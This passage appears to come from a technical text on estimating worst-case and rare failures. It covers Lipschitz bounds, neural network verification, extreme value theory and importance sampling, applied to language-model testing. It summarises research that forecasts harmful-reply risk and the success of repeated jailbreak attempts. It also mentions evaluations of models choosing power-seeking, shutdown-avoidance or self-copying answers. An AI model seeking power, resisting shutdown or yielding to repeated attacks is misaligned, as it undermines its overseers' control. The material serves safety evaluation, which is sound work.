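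In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) gave 18 AI models 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families, each with a seed question and three close variants. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model answers each prompt four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

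The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. On the stricter family score, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6% of families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and more reasoning time helped much less with those than with text.

The drop is large, but smaller than it would be if errors were independent. With single-try accuracies of 96% to 98%, independent errors would put the family scores between 52% and 72%. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, answered 97.8% of prompts correctly and passed 92.4% of families. Independent errors would have given it a family score of 70%, so its errors must cluster within families. These two scores imply that when Astra gets any of a family's 16 answers wrong, it gets about 4.6 wrong on average, compared with 1.2 if errors were independent.

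Clustering also widens the margin of error. Sixteen answers for each of 136 families make 2,176 answers, but answers within a family tend to be right or wrong together, so the number of independent results is closer to 136. Rojas reports that Kelly and colleagues account for this in their confidence intervals by resampling whole families. For a score of 92.4% on 136 families, the textbook margin is about ±4.5 percentage points.

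The scores don't estimate how often the models fail in everyday use, because the prompts are not a random sample of everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four tries. People also made mistakes on the questions. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, which is below the best models' single-try scores. Even if the families were a random sample of such tasks, a model that passed all 136 could fail up to 2.2% of similar families, at 95% confidence.

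## Bounding the worst value when nearby cases behave alike

If no test gives a severe result, the tester can bound how often severe results occur but not how severe they can be, because an untested input may behave unlike every tested one. If the tester knows that similar inputs have similar severities, each result also bounds the severity of nearby untested inputs. With enough tests, these bounds cover every input.

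### How fast severity can change

Suppose engineers know from the physics of a brake that its severity score changes by at most 0.02 for each degree of temperature. They test it at 12 temperatures, spaced 5 degrees apart, so that every temperature from −20°C to 40°C is within 2.5 degrees of a test. If the highest severity they see is 0.3, the severity anywhere in that range is at most 0.3 + 2.5 × 0.02, or 0.35.

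The figure of 0.02 per degree is a Lipschitz bound, named after the 19th-century mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the general definition. A function f has Lipschitz bound L if, for any two inputs x and x′,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d is a chosen measure of distance. Suppose every possible input is within ε/L of some test. The worst input is then within ε/L of a test, and that test's severity is lower by at most L × ε/L, which is ε. The true maximum is therefore at most ε above the sample maximum.

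This bound holds with certainty, so it needs no confidence level. The tester can choose the inputs instead of drawing them at random, and the bound applies to the supremum as well as the essential supremum.

However, the number of tests grows quickly with the number of inputs. Suppose each case consists of d inputs between 0 and 1, and the distance between two cases is the largest difference in any one input (the sup norm). Each test then covers a cube with sides of 2ε/L. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, the sides are 0.1, so covering the space takes 10ᵈ tests, or 10 billion when d = 10.

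| Dimensions | L = 1, ε = 0.25 | L = 1, ε = 0.05 | L = 10, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| 10 | 1,024 | 10 billion | 10²⁰ |

No arrangement of tests can reduce these numbers, because fewer cubes would not fill the space. If some input is more than ε/L from every test, severity could be 0 at every test and still exceed ε at that input without breaking the Lipschitz bound.

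The tester also has to know L and can't learn it from test results. The smallest valid L is the steepest change between any two inputs, which is itself a maximum. The tests give only a lower bound on it, because a narrow spike between two tested inputs could be far steeper than any change the tests found.

Some severity scores have no valid L. If severity is always 0 or 1 and the inputs vary continuously, severity jumps wherever the system goes from passing to failing. Brau and colleagues make the same point about classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. They apply the bound to the numerical scores a classifier uses to pick its answer, since those can change gradually.

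### Enough probability near the worst case

Another assumption, about probability instead of distance, is that at least a known share p of uses score within ε of the worst case. After n tests, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of uses score above the sample maximum. If 3/n is smaller than p, the sample maximum must be within ε of the worst case, because otherwise the whole share p would score above it. With the same confidence, no use then exceeds the sample maximum by more than ε, except possibly uses with probability zero.

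For example, suppose the highest severity in 1,000 tests is 0.4, and the tester knows that at least 0.3% of uses score within 0.1 of the worst case. The tester can then be 95% confident that the worst case is at most 0.5. This assumption would be false for System B, since only 0.001% of its uses score near 1. A tester who made it anyway would usually see 1,000 zeros and report a worst case of at most 0.1.

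*Scenario Approach for Minmax Optimization with Emphasis on the Nonconvex Case* (Assif P. K., Chatterjee and Banavar, 2019) uses a condition of this kind for problems in which an engineer also chooses a design. The number of samples its guarantee requires is proportional to 1/p, with an extra term for the variety of possible designs. The paper also proves that if p gets arbitrarily close to zero for some designs, the estimated worst case does not converge to the true one as the engineer draws more samples.

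A Lipschitz bound gives a value for p when the tester draws inputs uniformly at random from the unit cube. Every input within ε/L of the worst one scores within ε of the worst case, and these inputs fill at least (ε/L)ᵈ of the cube, even if the worst input is in a corner. With L = 1 and ε = 0.05, this share is 0.25% in two dimensions, so about 1,200 random tests are enough for 95% confidence. In ten dimensions, the same calculation gives 31 trillion.

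Assif P. K. and colleagues tested how the error grows with the dimension d. The task was to choose x between 0 and 1 to minimise the worst cost over all lists of d numbers between −1 and 1. The cost is xt − t², where t is the largest absolute value in the list. The best choice is x = 0, which gives a worst cost of 0 when every number in the list is 0. They replaced the full set of lists with random samples and averaged the error over 25 sets of samples.

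With a million samples, the error was still 0.25 in 20 dimensions and about 0.5 in 50, although the cost ranges only from −1 to 0.25. With numbers drawn from an unbounded normal distribution, the error was 0.45 in 20 dimensions and about 1.3 in 50.

The first result is easy to check. The sampled cost comes within 0.25 of the true worst case only if some list has all 20 of its numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. The probability that a random list does is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Reducing the error to 0.05 with 95% confidence would again take about 31 trillion samples, even though the cost at x = 0 is a smooth function with a Lipschitz bound of 2. But it is clear from the formula, without any sampling, that −t² is never above 0.

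### Proving a bound from the equations

Formal verification uses such formulas. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) distinguishes testing, which checks one input, from verification, which proves that a property holds for every input in a stated region. Verification can work on neural networks, which pass numbers through layers of simple arithmetic, because each network is a long but known formula. A verifier looks for a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. If it can show that none exists, it has proved the property, and the proof doesn't depend on a confidence level or a distribution of uses.

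The simplest method passes ranges of values through the network one layer at a time. In an example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs each lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer computes their sum and their difference, which both lie between −2 and 2. The next layer adds these two results. The ranges alone give bounds of −4 and 4 for the total. But the total is twice the first input, so it lies between −2 and 2. The bound is valid but twice as wide as necessary, and such errors build up over many layers.

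More precise methods track how each layer depends on the original inputs. If the bound is still too loose, the verifier can split the region into pieces and bound each one separately. For many common networks, this eventually gives a definite answer, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems used to test verifiers in 2025. Some involved tiny transformers, the type of network behind modern chatbots.

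| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Typical property to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | The turn advice meets set rules |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording leaves the label unchanged |
| Image transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 of its range leaves the label unchanged |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | About 150,000 | Changing one or more pixels leaves the label unchanged |

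The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main part of the competition, with 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples. Most of the competition's problems concerned small regions around particular inputs. A proof that small changes to one photograph don't affect its label doesn't extend to other photographs, and, as Brau and colleagues point out, it doesn't show that the label is right. Some problems covered every state of a control system, but the networks in those problems had only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters and two to six inputs.

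One entrant, SobolBox, sampled points spread across the region, refined the most extreme ones, and declared the property true if it found no violation. Under the strictest scoring rule, the organisers counted 55 of its answers as wrong or unsupported. Some counterexamples from other programs broke a property on one computer but not on another, so the organisers also scored the answers with an allowance for rounding errors of up to a millionth in those counterexamples. This raised SobolBox's count to 437. Four other programs had between 2 and 20 such answers under this rule, so the reliability of a claimed proof depends on the software that produced it.

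Memory is another limit. Vorobyov and Ilyushin describe a network with 1.5 megabytes of parameters for which the splitting search used about 1.5 gigabytes. They divided the parameters between two processors, which cut peak memory by 34–39% for large, simple networks when no splitting was needed, but didn't help with the splitting search, where the parameters took up less than 0.1% of the memory.

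Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) say in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that verification of transformers that process text is "at a very early stage". In models of up to six layers that classify reviews as positive or negative, they looked for the largest change to a single word's numerical representation that provably leaves the classification unchanged. Their more precise method could certify changes up to 3.6 times as large as the previous best method could, but it took 11 to 16 minutes per case on average for the six-layer models.

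### Networks built to change slowly

Developers can also design a network so that they know L in advance. Brau and colleagues explain that the Lipschitz bound of a network is at most the product of the bounds of its layers. If every layer has a bound of 1, so does the network. For an ordinary trained network, the product is still a valid bound but usually far too large to be useful. For example, fifty layers with a bound of 2 each give 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

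If L is known, it gives a lower bound on how far an input must move to change a classifier's answer. For straight-line distance, this bound is the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.3 and L is 1, no change smaller than about 0.42 can alter the answer. Computing the bound takes one run of the network and no search for counterexamples.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) describes image classifiers of this kind with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so size alone doesn't rule out a useful L. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, their certified accuracy was up to 8% higher than that of earlier networks of this type. Certified accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly with a guarantee that changes up to a given size won't alter the label.

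Keeping L small has reduced accuracy much more in transformers trained on text. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, trained a model with 145 million parameters and kept its Lipschitz bound below 10. It reached 21% accuracy on internet text, compared with 39.4% for a similar unconstrained model. To match that model's accuracy, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. With an L that large, covering even a single input between 0 and 1 to within ε = 0.05 would take 10²⁶⁵ tests.

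The model's real sensitivity may be far lower than its bound of 10²⁶⁴. On one batch of 393,000 pieces of text, the largest value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. But 160 is the maximum of a sample, so it doesn't prove that a smaller L is valid.

### When one word changes the answer

For language models, even choosing a useful measure of distance is hard. Suppose we count the words that differ between two requests. Changing one word can turn a harmless request into a dangerous one, so severity might go from 0 to 1, and the smallest L we can safely assume is 1 per word. To bound the maximum to within 0.05, every possible request would have to be within 0.05 words of a test. Different requests differ by at least one word, so the tester would have to try them all. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible sequences of 100 words.

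We could instead measure distance between the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent words. These numbers vary continuously, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region around a word may contain few other meaningful words. A proof for that region could therefore cover almost no real rewordings, even though attackers can fool some language classifiers just by replacing words with synonyms.

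The sentence classifiers in the 2025 competition came closer to real rewordings. Their developers generated variants of each sentence, used a language model to convert them into numbers, and drew a box around those numbers. Verifiers then had to prove that the classifier gave the right label everywhere in the box. But the proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier, not the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rewording may fall outside the box.

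*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) says that a complete mathematical account of robustness for text is an open problem and that two leading verification techniques still work only on small networks. But it predicts that developers will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters.

Assuming that enough probability lies near the worst case doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a model gives its most harmful reply only to one exact phrase. The probability near the worst case is then the share of uses that contain that phrase, and a tester who has never seen the phrase has no basis for a lower limit on that share.

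## Extrapolating from the worst results seen

A Lipschitz bound and a minimum share of uses near the worst case both have to come from outside the test results. With extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods, storms and losses, a tester tries to learn more from the results themselves. The tester measures how quickly severe results become rarer near the top of the sample, fits a curve to those results, and extends it past the highest one. The estimate depends on the assumption that the same pattern continues beyond the sample.

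### Three limits for the highest result

Averages of many independent results approach a normal distribution, whatever distribution the results came from, as long as its variance is finite. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for maxima. Take the highest of n independent results, subtract a number that may depend on n, and divide by a positive number that may also depend on n. If this rescaled maximum settles into a limiting distribution that isn't a single point, the limit must be one of three types, called Weibull, Gumbel and Fréchet. One formula covers all three:

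G(z) = exp(−(1 + ξz)^(−1/ξ))

G(z) is the probability that the rescaled maximum is at most z, and ξ is the shape parameter. The formula applies where 1 + ξz is positive, and when ξ is 0 it becomes exp(−e^(−z)).

Suppose a cost exceeds x with probability e^(−x). All n costs stay below ln n + z with probability (1 − e^(−z)/n)ⁿ, which tends to the Gumbel distribution, exp(−e^(−z)), as n grows. The highest cost is therefore about ln n, with a spread that doesn't depend on n.

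| Type | Shape | Example | Effect of ten times as many tests on the highest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | ξ < 0 | Severities spread evenly from 0 to 1 (ξ = −1) | Its distance from 1 shrinks about tenfold |
| Gumbel | ξ = 0 | Chance of exceeding x is e^(−x) | It rises by about 2.3 |
| Fréchet | ξ > 0 | Chance of exceeding x is 1/x² (ξ = 0.5) | It becomes about 3.2 times as large |

A negative ξ means the distribution has a finite worst case. If the chance of a result within ε of that worst case is proportional to ε^β, as in the earlier formula for how fast the sample maximum approaches it, then ξ = −1/β.

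The theorem doesn't guarantee that a limit exists. For System B, which scores 1 on one use in 100,000 and 0 otherwise, the highest result is almost always 0 in small samples and almost always 1 in very large ones, and no rescaling turns this into any of the three types. The theorem also doesn't give the number of tests needed for the limit to be a good approximation.

### Fitting the results above a threshold

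A second theorem, by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, allows the tester to use more than one result per sample. If maxima have one of the three limits, then results above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X > x, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The shape ξ is the same as before, and the scale σ sets how far results typically go beyond u. When ξ is 0, the right side becomes exp(−(x − u)/σ). When ξ is negative, the right side reaches zero at x = u − σ/ξ, which is the estimated worst case. When ξ is 0 or positive, the right side never reaches zero, so the fit gives no finite worst case.

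Suppose 50 of 1,000 results exceed a threshold of 0.6, and the fitted scale is 0.1. The tester estimates the share of all uses above a higher severity by multiplying 5% by the fitted probability that a result above 0.6 also exceeds that severity.

| Shape ξ | Estimated worst case | Uses above 0.7 | Uses above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 1.0 | 1.6% | 0.02% |
| 0 | No endpoint | 1.8% | 0.25% |
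| 0.25 | No endpoint | 2.0% | 0.5% |

In 1,000 tests, these four curves predict about 13, 16, 18 and 20 results above 0.7. Each count varies by about four by chance, so the tests barely distinguish the curves, but the curves give very different worst cases. (No severity can exceed 1, so a fit without an endpoint leaves the tester with the ceiling of the scale.)

The usual large-sample formula for the standard error of ξ is (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of results above the threshold. With 50 such results and a fitted ξ of −0.25, the 95% margin is about ±0.2. If the scale parameter stays at 0.1, the estimated worst case could be anywhere from about 0.82 to the maximum possible score. Cutting the margin to ±0.05 takes about 860 results above the threshold, or 17,000 tests. Lowering the threshold would give more results from the same tests, but the generalized Pareto formula is accurate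 only for high thresholds.

### How much it helps to know the family

Extrapolation works much better when the tester knows which family the distribution belongs to. If results are normally distributed, for example, their mean and standard deviation determine the entire curve, including the part beyond the worst result seen. The tester can estimate both from results in the middle of the distribution.

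In *Data-Driven Estimation of Tail Probabilities under Varying Distributional Assumptions* (2025), Ahn, Juneja and colleagues worked out how many samples a tester needs to estimate a small probability p. Estimating it by counting takes a number proportional to 1/p. Assuming a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the number grows only with ln(1/p). It grows with the square of ln(1/p) for normal distributions with an unknown standard deviation, exponential distributions, and Pareto distributions, in which the chance of exceeding x falls as a power of x. The table uses a standard approximation to show how many samples it takes to estimate a probability of one in a million to within 10% with 95% confidence.

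| What the tester knows | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the shape | 384 million |
| Normal, unknown standard deviation | 116,000 |
| Exponential, or Pareto with a known minimum | 73,000 |
| Normal, known standard deviation | 9,400 |

Estimating a probability of one in a billion by counting takes 1,000 times as many samples as estimating one in a million, but using the exponential family takes only 2.25 times as many.

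Choosing the wrong family of distributions can cause a far larger error than having too few samples. Ahn and colleagues give the example of a dataset with a mean of 10 and a variance of 2. A normal distribution fitted to the data puts the chance of exceeding 16.3 at about 4 in a million. A generalized Pareto distribution fitted to the same data gives a probability about 1,000 times as high.

The generalized Pareto model is meant for testers who don't know the distribution's family, but it needs much more data. In simulations where the data followed this model exactly, with a shape of 0.5, a widely used fitting method needed more samples than counting did unless the target probability was below about one in a million. With a slightly different heavy-tailed distribution, Ahn and colleagues couldn't estimate a probability of about one in a million to within 10%, even with more than a billion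 samples and a wide range of thresholds. Counting would find about 1,000 such results in a billion samples, enough for a margin of about ±6%. Severities with a ceiling may behave differently from these heavy-tailed data. Still, the method is mainly useful for probabilities too small to estimate by counting, and testers can't check its estimates of those.

Ahn and colleagues also warn against pairing a tiny estimate with an ordinary confidence level. If a tester reports a failure probability of one in a million with 95% confidence, a cautious assessor might assume certain failure in the other 5% of cases, which gives an overall failure probability of about 5%. Reducing that 5% chance of error to one in a million takes only about four times as many samples, if the tester has the right family.

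### Why the distribution of the maximum can't be learned in general

A tester who knows nothing about the tail can't reliably estimate how severe the worst of another 1,000 results is likely to be. This is easier than bounding the worst case, because the future sample is no larger than the test sample.

Suppose System D's severities are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, and System E is the same except that its highest 0.07% of results move up to severity 1. For either system, there is about a 50% chance that none of 1,000 tests falls in that top 0.07%, in which case samples from the two systems look alike. The probability that the next 1,000 results are all at most 0.5 is 100% for System D but about 50% for System E, so any single estimate of it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one of them. Since the samples look alike about half the time, every method must make an error this large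 in at least about a quarter of test runs for at least one system.

Novak (2016), in *Non-parametric lower bounds and information functions*, gives the same two constants, an error of at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/4, for an even spread from 0 to 1 and a slightly altered version of it. As in the earlier proof, more tests don't remove the problem, because a smaller alteration is then enough to cause it. Novak also states a result for a single fixed distribution: for any method of estimating the distribution of the maximum, there is some distribution for which the probability of an error of at least 1/9 doesn't settle below 1/3, however large the sample gets.

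A method is consistent if its error tends to zero as the sample grows. Novak (2009), in *Lower bounds to the accuracy of sample maximum estimation*, concludes that consistent estimation of the maximum's distribution is impossible in general. Beirlant and Devroye (1999), in *On the impossibility of estimating densities in the extreme tail*, prove a similar result for the maximum's density, the curve that shows how probability is spread over its possible values. For any method, they find a distribution on which it fails, even though that distribution's own density is perfectly smooth and has only one peak.

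Extreme value theory avoids these results by assuming that the tail has a regular form, but estimating that form can still take many samples. Novak studies distributions in which the chance of a result within ε of a known endpoint is close to ε^β, with a relative discrepancy of at most a constant times ε^(bβ). No method can estimate β across this whole class with an error that shrinks faster than n^(−b/(1+2b)), where n is the number of tests. For b = 1, this rate is the inverse cube root of n, so halving the error takes about eight times as many tests.

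### Forecasting the riskiest request

Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory to forecast how a language model will behave over far more requests than its developer has tested. If 1,000 requests get no harmful replies, the results are 1,000 zeros, which have no tail to fit. Jones and colleagues therefore work with query risk, the chance that a given request gets a harmful reply. Two requests that get harmless replies in a test might have query risks of one in a million and one in a thousand.

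They convert each query risk p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which is about −2.6 for a risk of one in a million, −1.5 for 1% and 0.4 for 50%, and which rises without limit as the risk approaches 100%. The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Measure the query risk of each test request and convert it into a score.
2. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one calculate the share of test requests that score at least as high.
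3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score there is −(ln n + b)/a, and the corresponding risk is the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

The generalized Pareto formula gives a straight line when ξ is 0. With a straight line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −ln p by the same factor. If the fitted line puts the riskiest of 100 requests at one in 100 million and the riskiest of 1,000 at one in a million, that factor is 0.75. The forecast for the riskiest request is then about 0.003% among 10,000 requests, 0.04% among 100,000 and 0.3% among a million.

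Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each, using 100,000 requests about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Measuring the risk of every possible harmful reply would have taken a lot of computation, so for most forecasts they used the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute in a single run of the model. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, then compared the forecasts with the true values.

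As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which amounts to assuming that −ln p is log-normal. They also forecast the share of requests whose risk exceeds a set level, and the chance of at least one harmful reply if each request gets one reply.

| | Extreme value method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest risk: average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Highest risk: how often the forecast was too low | 34% | 72% |
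| Share of requests above a set risk: average error, in powers of ten | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply: average error, in powers of ten | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, and 2.4 is a factor of about 250. The extreme value method was usually informative, coming within a factor of ten of the true highest risk in 72% of cases. But since its average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, the other 28% of forecasts must have been off by at least 3.4 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 2,500.

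Increasing the test set from 100 requests to 1,000 reduced the extreme value method's average error by 0.68 powers of ten, but the baseline's by only 0.08. This makes sense because ordinary requests mostly determine the baseline's fit, while a larger test set gives the extreme value method ten scores from further up the tail.

In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 real replies from Claude 3.5 Haiku per request, or 500 for topics where harmful replies were rarer, and counted those that contained a key term for the substance. Forecasts of the highest risk were off by an average of 0.17 powers of ten, much less than before. The risks were also higher, which makes them easier to measure and leaves less room for errors of many powers of ten. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted that the highest risk would exceed 50%.

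Jones and colleagues also tested the forecasting method on behaviour that nobody was deliberately provoking. They generated 100,000 sets of background instructions for an AI assistant and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. The gap was smaller in the cases that matter most to a tester, where no probability in the test exceeded 50%. There, the average errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The researchers acknowledge that a model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does in open-ended work.

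### How far the line can be trusted

The straight line is an assumption. Jones and colleagues support it partly by analogy with language model training, where the logarithm of the error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. They expect a similar line here because taking the riskiest of n requests is also a kind of optimisation. They add that many distributions have maxima of the Gumbel type. But extreme value theory also allows the other two types, and they leave testing which type fits to future work.

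The line has no endpoint, so it predicts that the highest risk will approach 100% for any model that receives enough requests. If a model's risk never exceeds 1% on any request, the forecast will eventually be too high. In a related experiment, Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Overestimating risk is safer than making the baseline's error, but it means the method can't show that a model has no high-risk requests.

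They also acknowledge that using only ten scores makes the forecast sensitive to which requests are in the test. If the tail is a straight line, ten scores give its slope with a standard error of at least about 30%. In the example above, even if the tester knew that the riskiest of 1,000 requests had a risk of exactly one in a million, the uncertainty in the slope would give a 95% range of roughly 0.0015% to 0.4% for the riskiest of 100,000. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates to the method.

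Public use may involve billions of requests, while the researchers' longest experimental forecasts of the highest risk went from 100 requests to 90,000. The researchers reply that the forecast depends on the logarithm of the number of requests, so reaching a billion takes only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 to a billion takes six tenfold steps, about twice as many as in their longest tests, and any error in the slope makes the forecast less accurate with each step.

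### New wordings and repeated attempts

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* criticises this work for using the probability of a specific answer in place of the real query risk, although the smaller experiment did use real replies. The 2026 paper estimates query risk directly, with a more efficient sampling method, for 309 harmful requests in 25 wordings each. It splits these 7,725 requests at random, using 30% as a test set and the rest to stand in for future use.

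Its forecast doesn't fit a curve at all. If F(τ) is the share of test requests with a risk of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new requests has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

The forecasts closely matched the risks in the other 70%. The formula requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it gives zero for risks higher than any in the test set, however large n is. It is also unreliable just below the highest risk in the test set. If exactly one of the roughly 2,300 test requests has a risk above τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of the 5,400 remaining requests does too. But the exact 95% interval for the underlying share of such requests is consistent with a chance anywhere from about 6% to almost 100%.

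The random split also makes the task easier than forecasting new requests. Each request has 25 wordings, so nearly every request in the larger set also appears in the test set with different wording. Rewording a request can change its risk by several powers of ten, so the forecasts aren't trivial, but they cover new wordings of known requests, not new kinds of request.

A related problem is predicting what happens when someone keeps trying the same harmful requests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the share of 159 requests that get at least one harmful reply in N attempts. The simplest approach treats the observed rate of harmful replies to each request as exact. A request that gets no harmful replies in 100 attempts is then predicted never to get one. But if its true rate is 0.5%, it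 has a 61% chance of getting no harmful replies in 100 attempts and less than a 1% chance of getting none in 1,000.

Their method, SABER, assumes that success rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family for numbers between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Averaging the chance of surviving N attempts over this distribution gives a simple rule for large N. The share of requests that still haven't produced a harmful reply is approximately proportional to N^(−α). If a share s of requests has produced one after n attempts, the forecast for N attempts is

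1 − (1 − s) × (n/N)^α

With s = 60% after 100 attempts and α = 0.2, for example, the forecast is 75% after 1,000 attempts and 84% after 10,000.

Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts to predict the result of 1,000 for 12 combinations of attack method, model and judge. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points and their largest was about 6, while the simplest approach had an average error of 12.04. They also used the formula in reverse to predict how many attempts it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. In three cases, the predictions were 466, 382 and 197, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. An attack method that did worse than another on the first attempt sometimes overtook it after about 15 attempts, so a ranking based on single attempts can be misleading.

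This forecast depends on the requests with the lowest success rates, because those are the ones left after many attempts. A Beta distribution has no group of requests with a rate of exactly zero, so SABER predicts that the share will approach 100%. If the model would always refuse a tenth of the requests, the true share would level off at 90%. After a hundred attempts, those requests can't be distinguished from ones that succeed once in 10,000 attempts. The difference matters little at 1,000 attempts but a great deal at a million. Feng and colleagues caution that the fitted parameters are specific to the chosen requests, attack, model and judge, and that the forecast may change if the requests do.

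### Failures with a separate cause

A fitted tail can predict only failures that follow the same pattern as the test results. Suppose most of a system's severities follow the earlier curve with ξ = −0.5, which ends at 0.8, but an unrelated software fault gives severity 1 on one use in 100,000. As in the earlier mixture proof, 1,000 tests will usually miss the fault, and the tester will then estimate a worst case of about 0.8 instead of 1. The margin of error for ξ doesn't account for the fault, because it includes only chance variation within the fitted family.

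Forecasts of query risk have the same weakness. Suppose one request in 50,000 contains a phrase that always gets a harmful reply. A test of 1,000 requests has a 98% chance of missing the phrase, in which case the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests. In the earlier example, the forecast for the highest risk among 100,000 requests was 0.04%. But the phrase has an 86% chance of appearing in at least one of those requests, which would make the highest risk 100%.

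Query risk is more useful for weaknesses that affect many requests to different degrees. A request that gets a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries will almost certainly pass a single test, but its score still contributes to the forecast. The experiments by Jones and colleagues suggest that the tail often continues smoothly from 1,000 requests to 90,000. However, one model wrote all the requests about each substance from the same instructions. They were therefore probably more alike than real users' requests, and less likely to include one that triggers a separate kind of failure.

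Jones and colleagues didn't study changes in the mix of requests, and they note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt to it. They hope that past traffic or a small public trial will be representative enough for many risks. They also point out that the main alternative, searching directly for inputs that cause failures, can find failures too rare to matter in practice or miss important ones by looking in the wrong place. They suggest updating the forecast while the model is in use. That could give advance warning of a risk that grows gradually with the number of requests, but a failure with a separate cause would affect the forecast only after a request had triggered it.

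A tester can check part of the assumption in advance by using results from 1,000 requests to forecast results for 10,000, and then testing all 10,000. An accurate forecast is evidence that the pattern holds for risks found in about one request in 10,000. But the check has a 99% chance of missing a separate fault that affects one request in a million.

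## Estimating rare failures without waiting for them

Counting failures directly avoids any assumption about the shape of the tail but takes far more tests than fitting a curve. To estimate System B's failure probability of 1 in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10%, a tester needs to see about 100 failures, which takes about 10 million requests. Importance sampling can reduce this to fewer than a thousand requests. The tester draws cases from an altered distribution in which failures are more common, then reweights the results to match the real distribution.

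### Drawing cases where failures are commoner

Let P(x) be the probability of case x in expected use, and Q(x) its probability under the altered distribution. Let h(x) be 1 if the system fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. After n independent draws from Q, the tester estimates the failure probability as

(1/n) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ), for i from 1 to n

Each case x has weight P(x)/Q(x). If a case comes up 50 times as often under Q as in expected use, a failure on it counts as 1/50 of a failure.

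The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true value. Each draw turns out to be x with probability Q(x), so the average contribution of one draw is

Σ Q(x) × h(x) × P(x)/Q(x) = Σ P(x) × h(x)

Q(x) cancels, which leaves the total probability of all failing cases in expected use. This works only if Q gives a positive probability to every failure that can occur in expected use.

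Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is longer than 5,000 words, and System B fails on 10% of those long requests but never on shorter ones. Its failure probability is then 0.00001, as before. A tester who draws only long requests sees failures 10% of the time. Long requests are 10,000 times as common in the test as in expected use, so each has a weight of 0.0001. If 90 of 900 draws fail, the estimate is 90 × 0.0001/900, or 0.00001.

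If each sample is a failure with probability r and all failures have the same weight, the standard error of an estimate from n samples is √((1 − r)/(rn)) times the true value. A standard error of 10% of the true value therefore requires n = 100(1 − r)/r samples, which is about 10 million when r = 0.00001 and 900 when r = 0.1.

Unequal weights reduce the saving because a few failures with large weights can dominate the total. If the standard deviation of the weights among failures is three times their mean, the tester needs 9,900 draws instead of 900.

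### When the altered distribution misses a kind of failure

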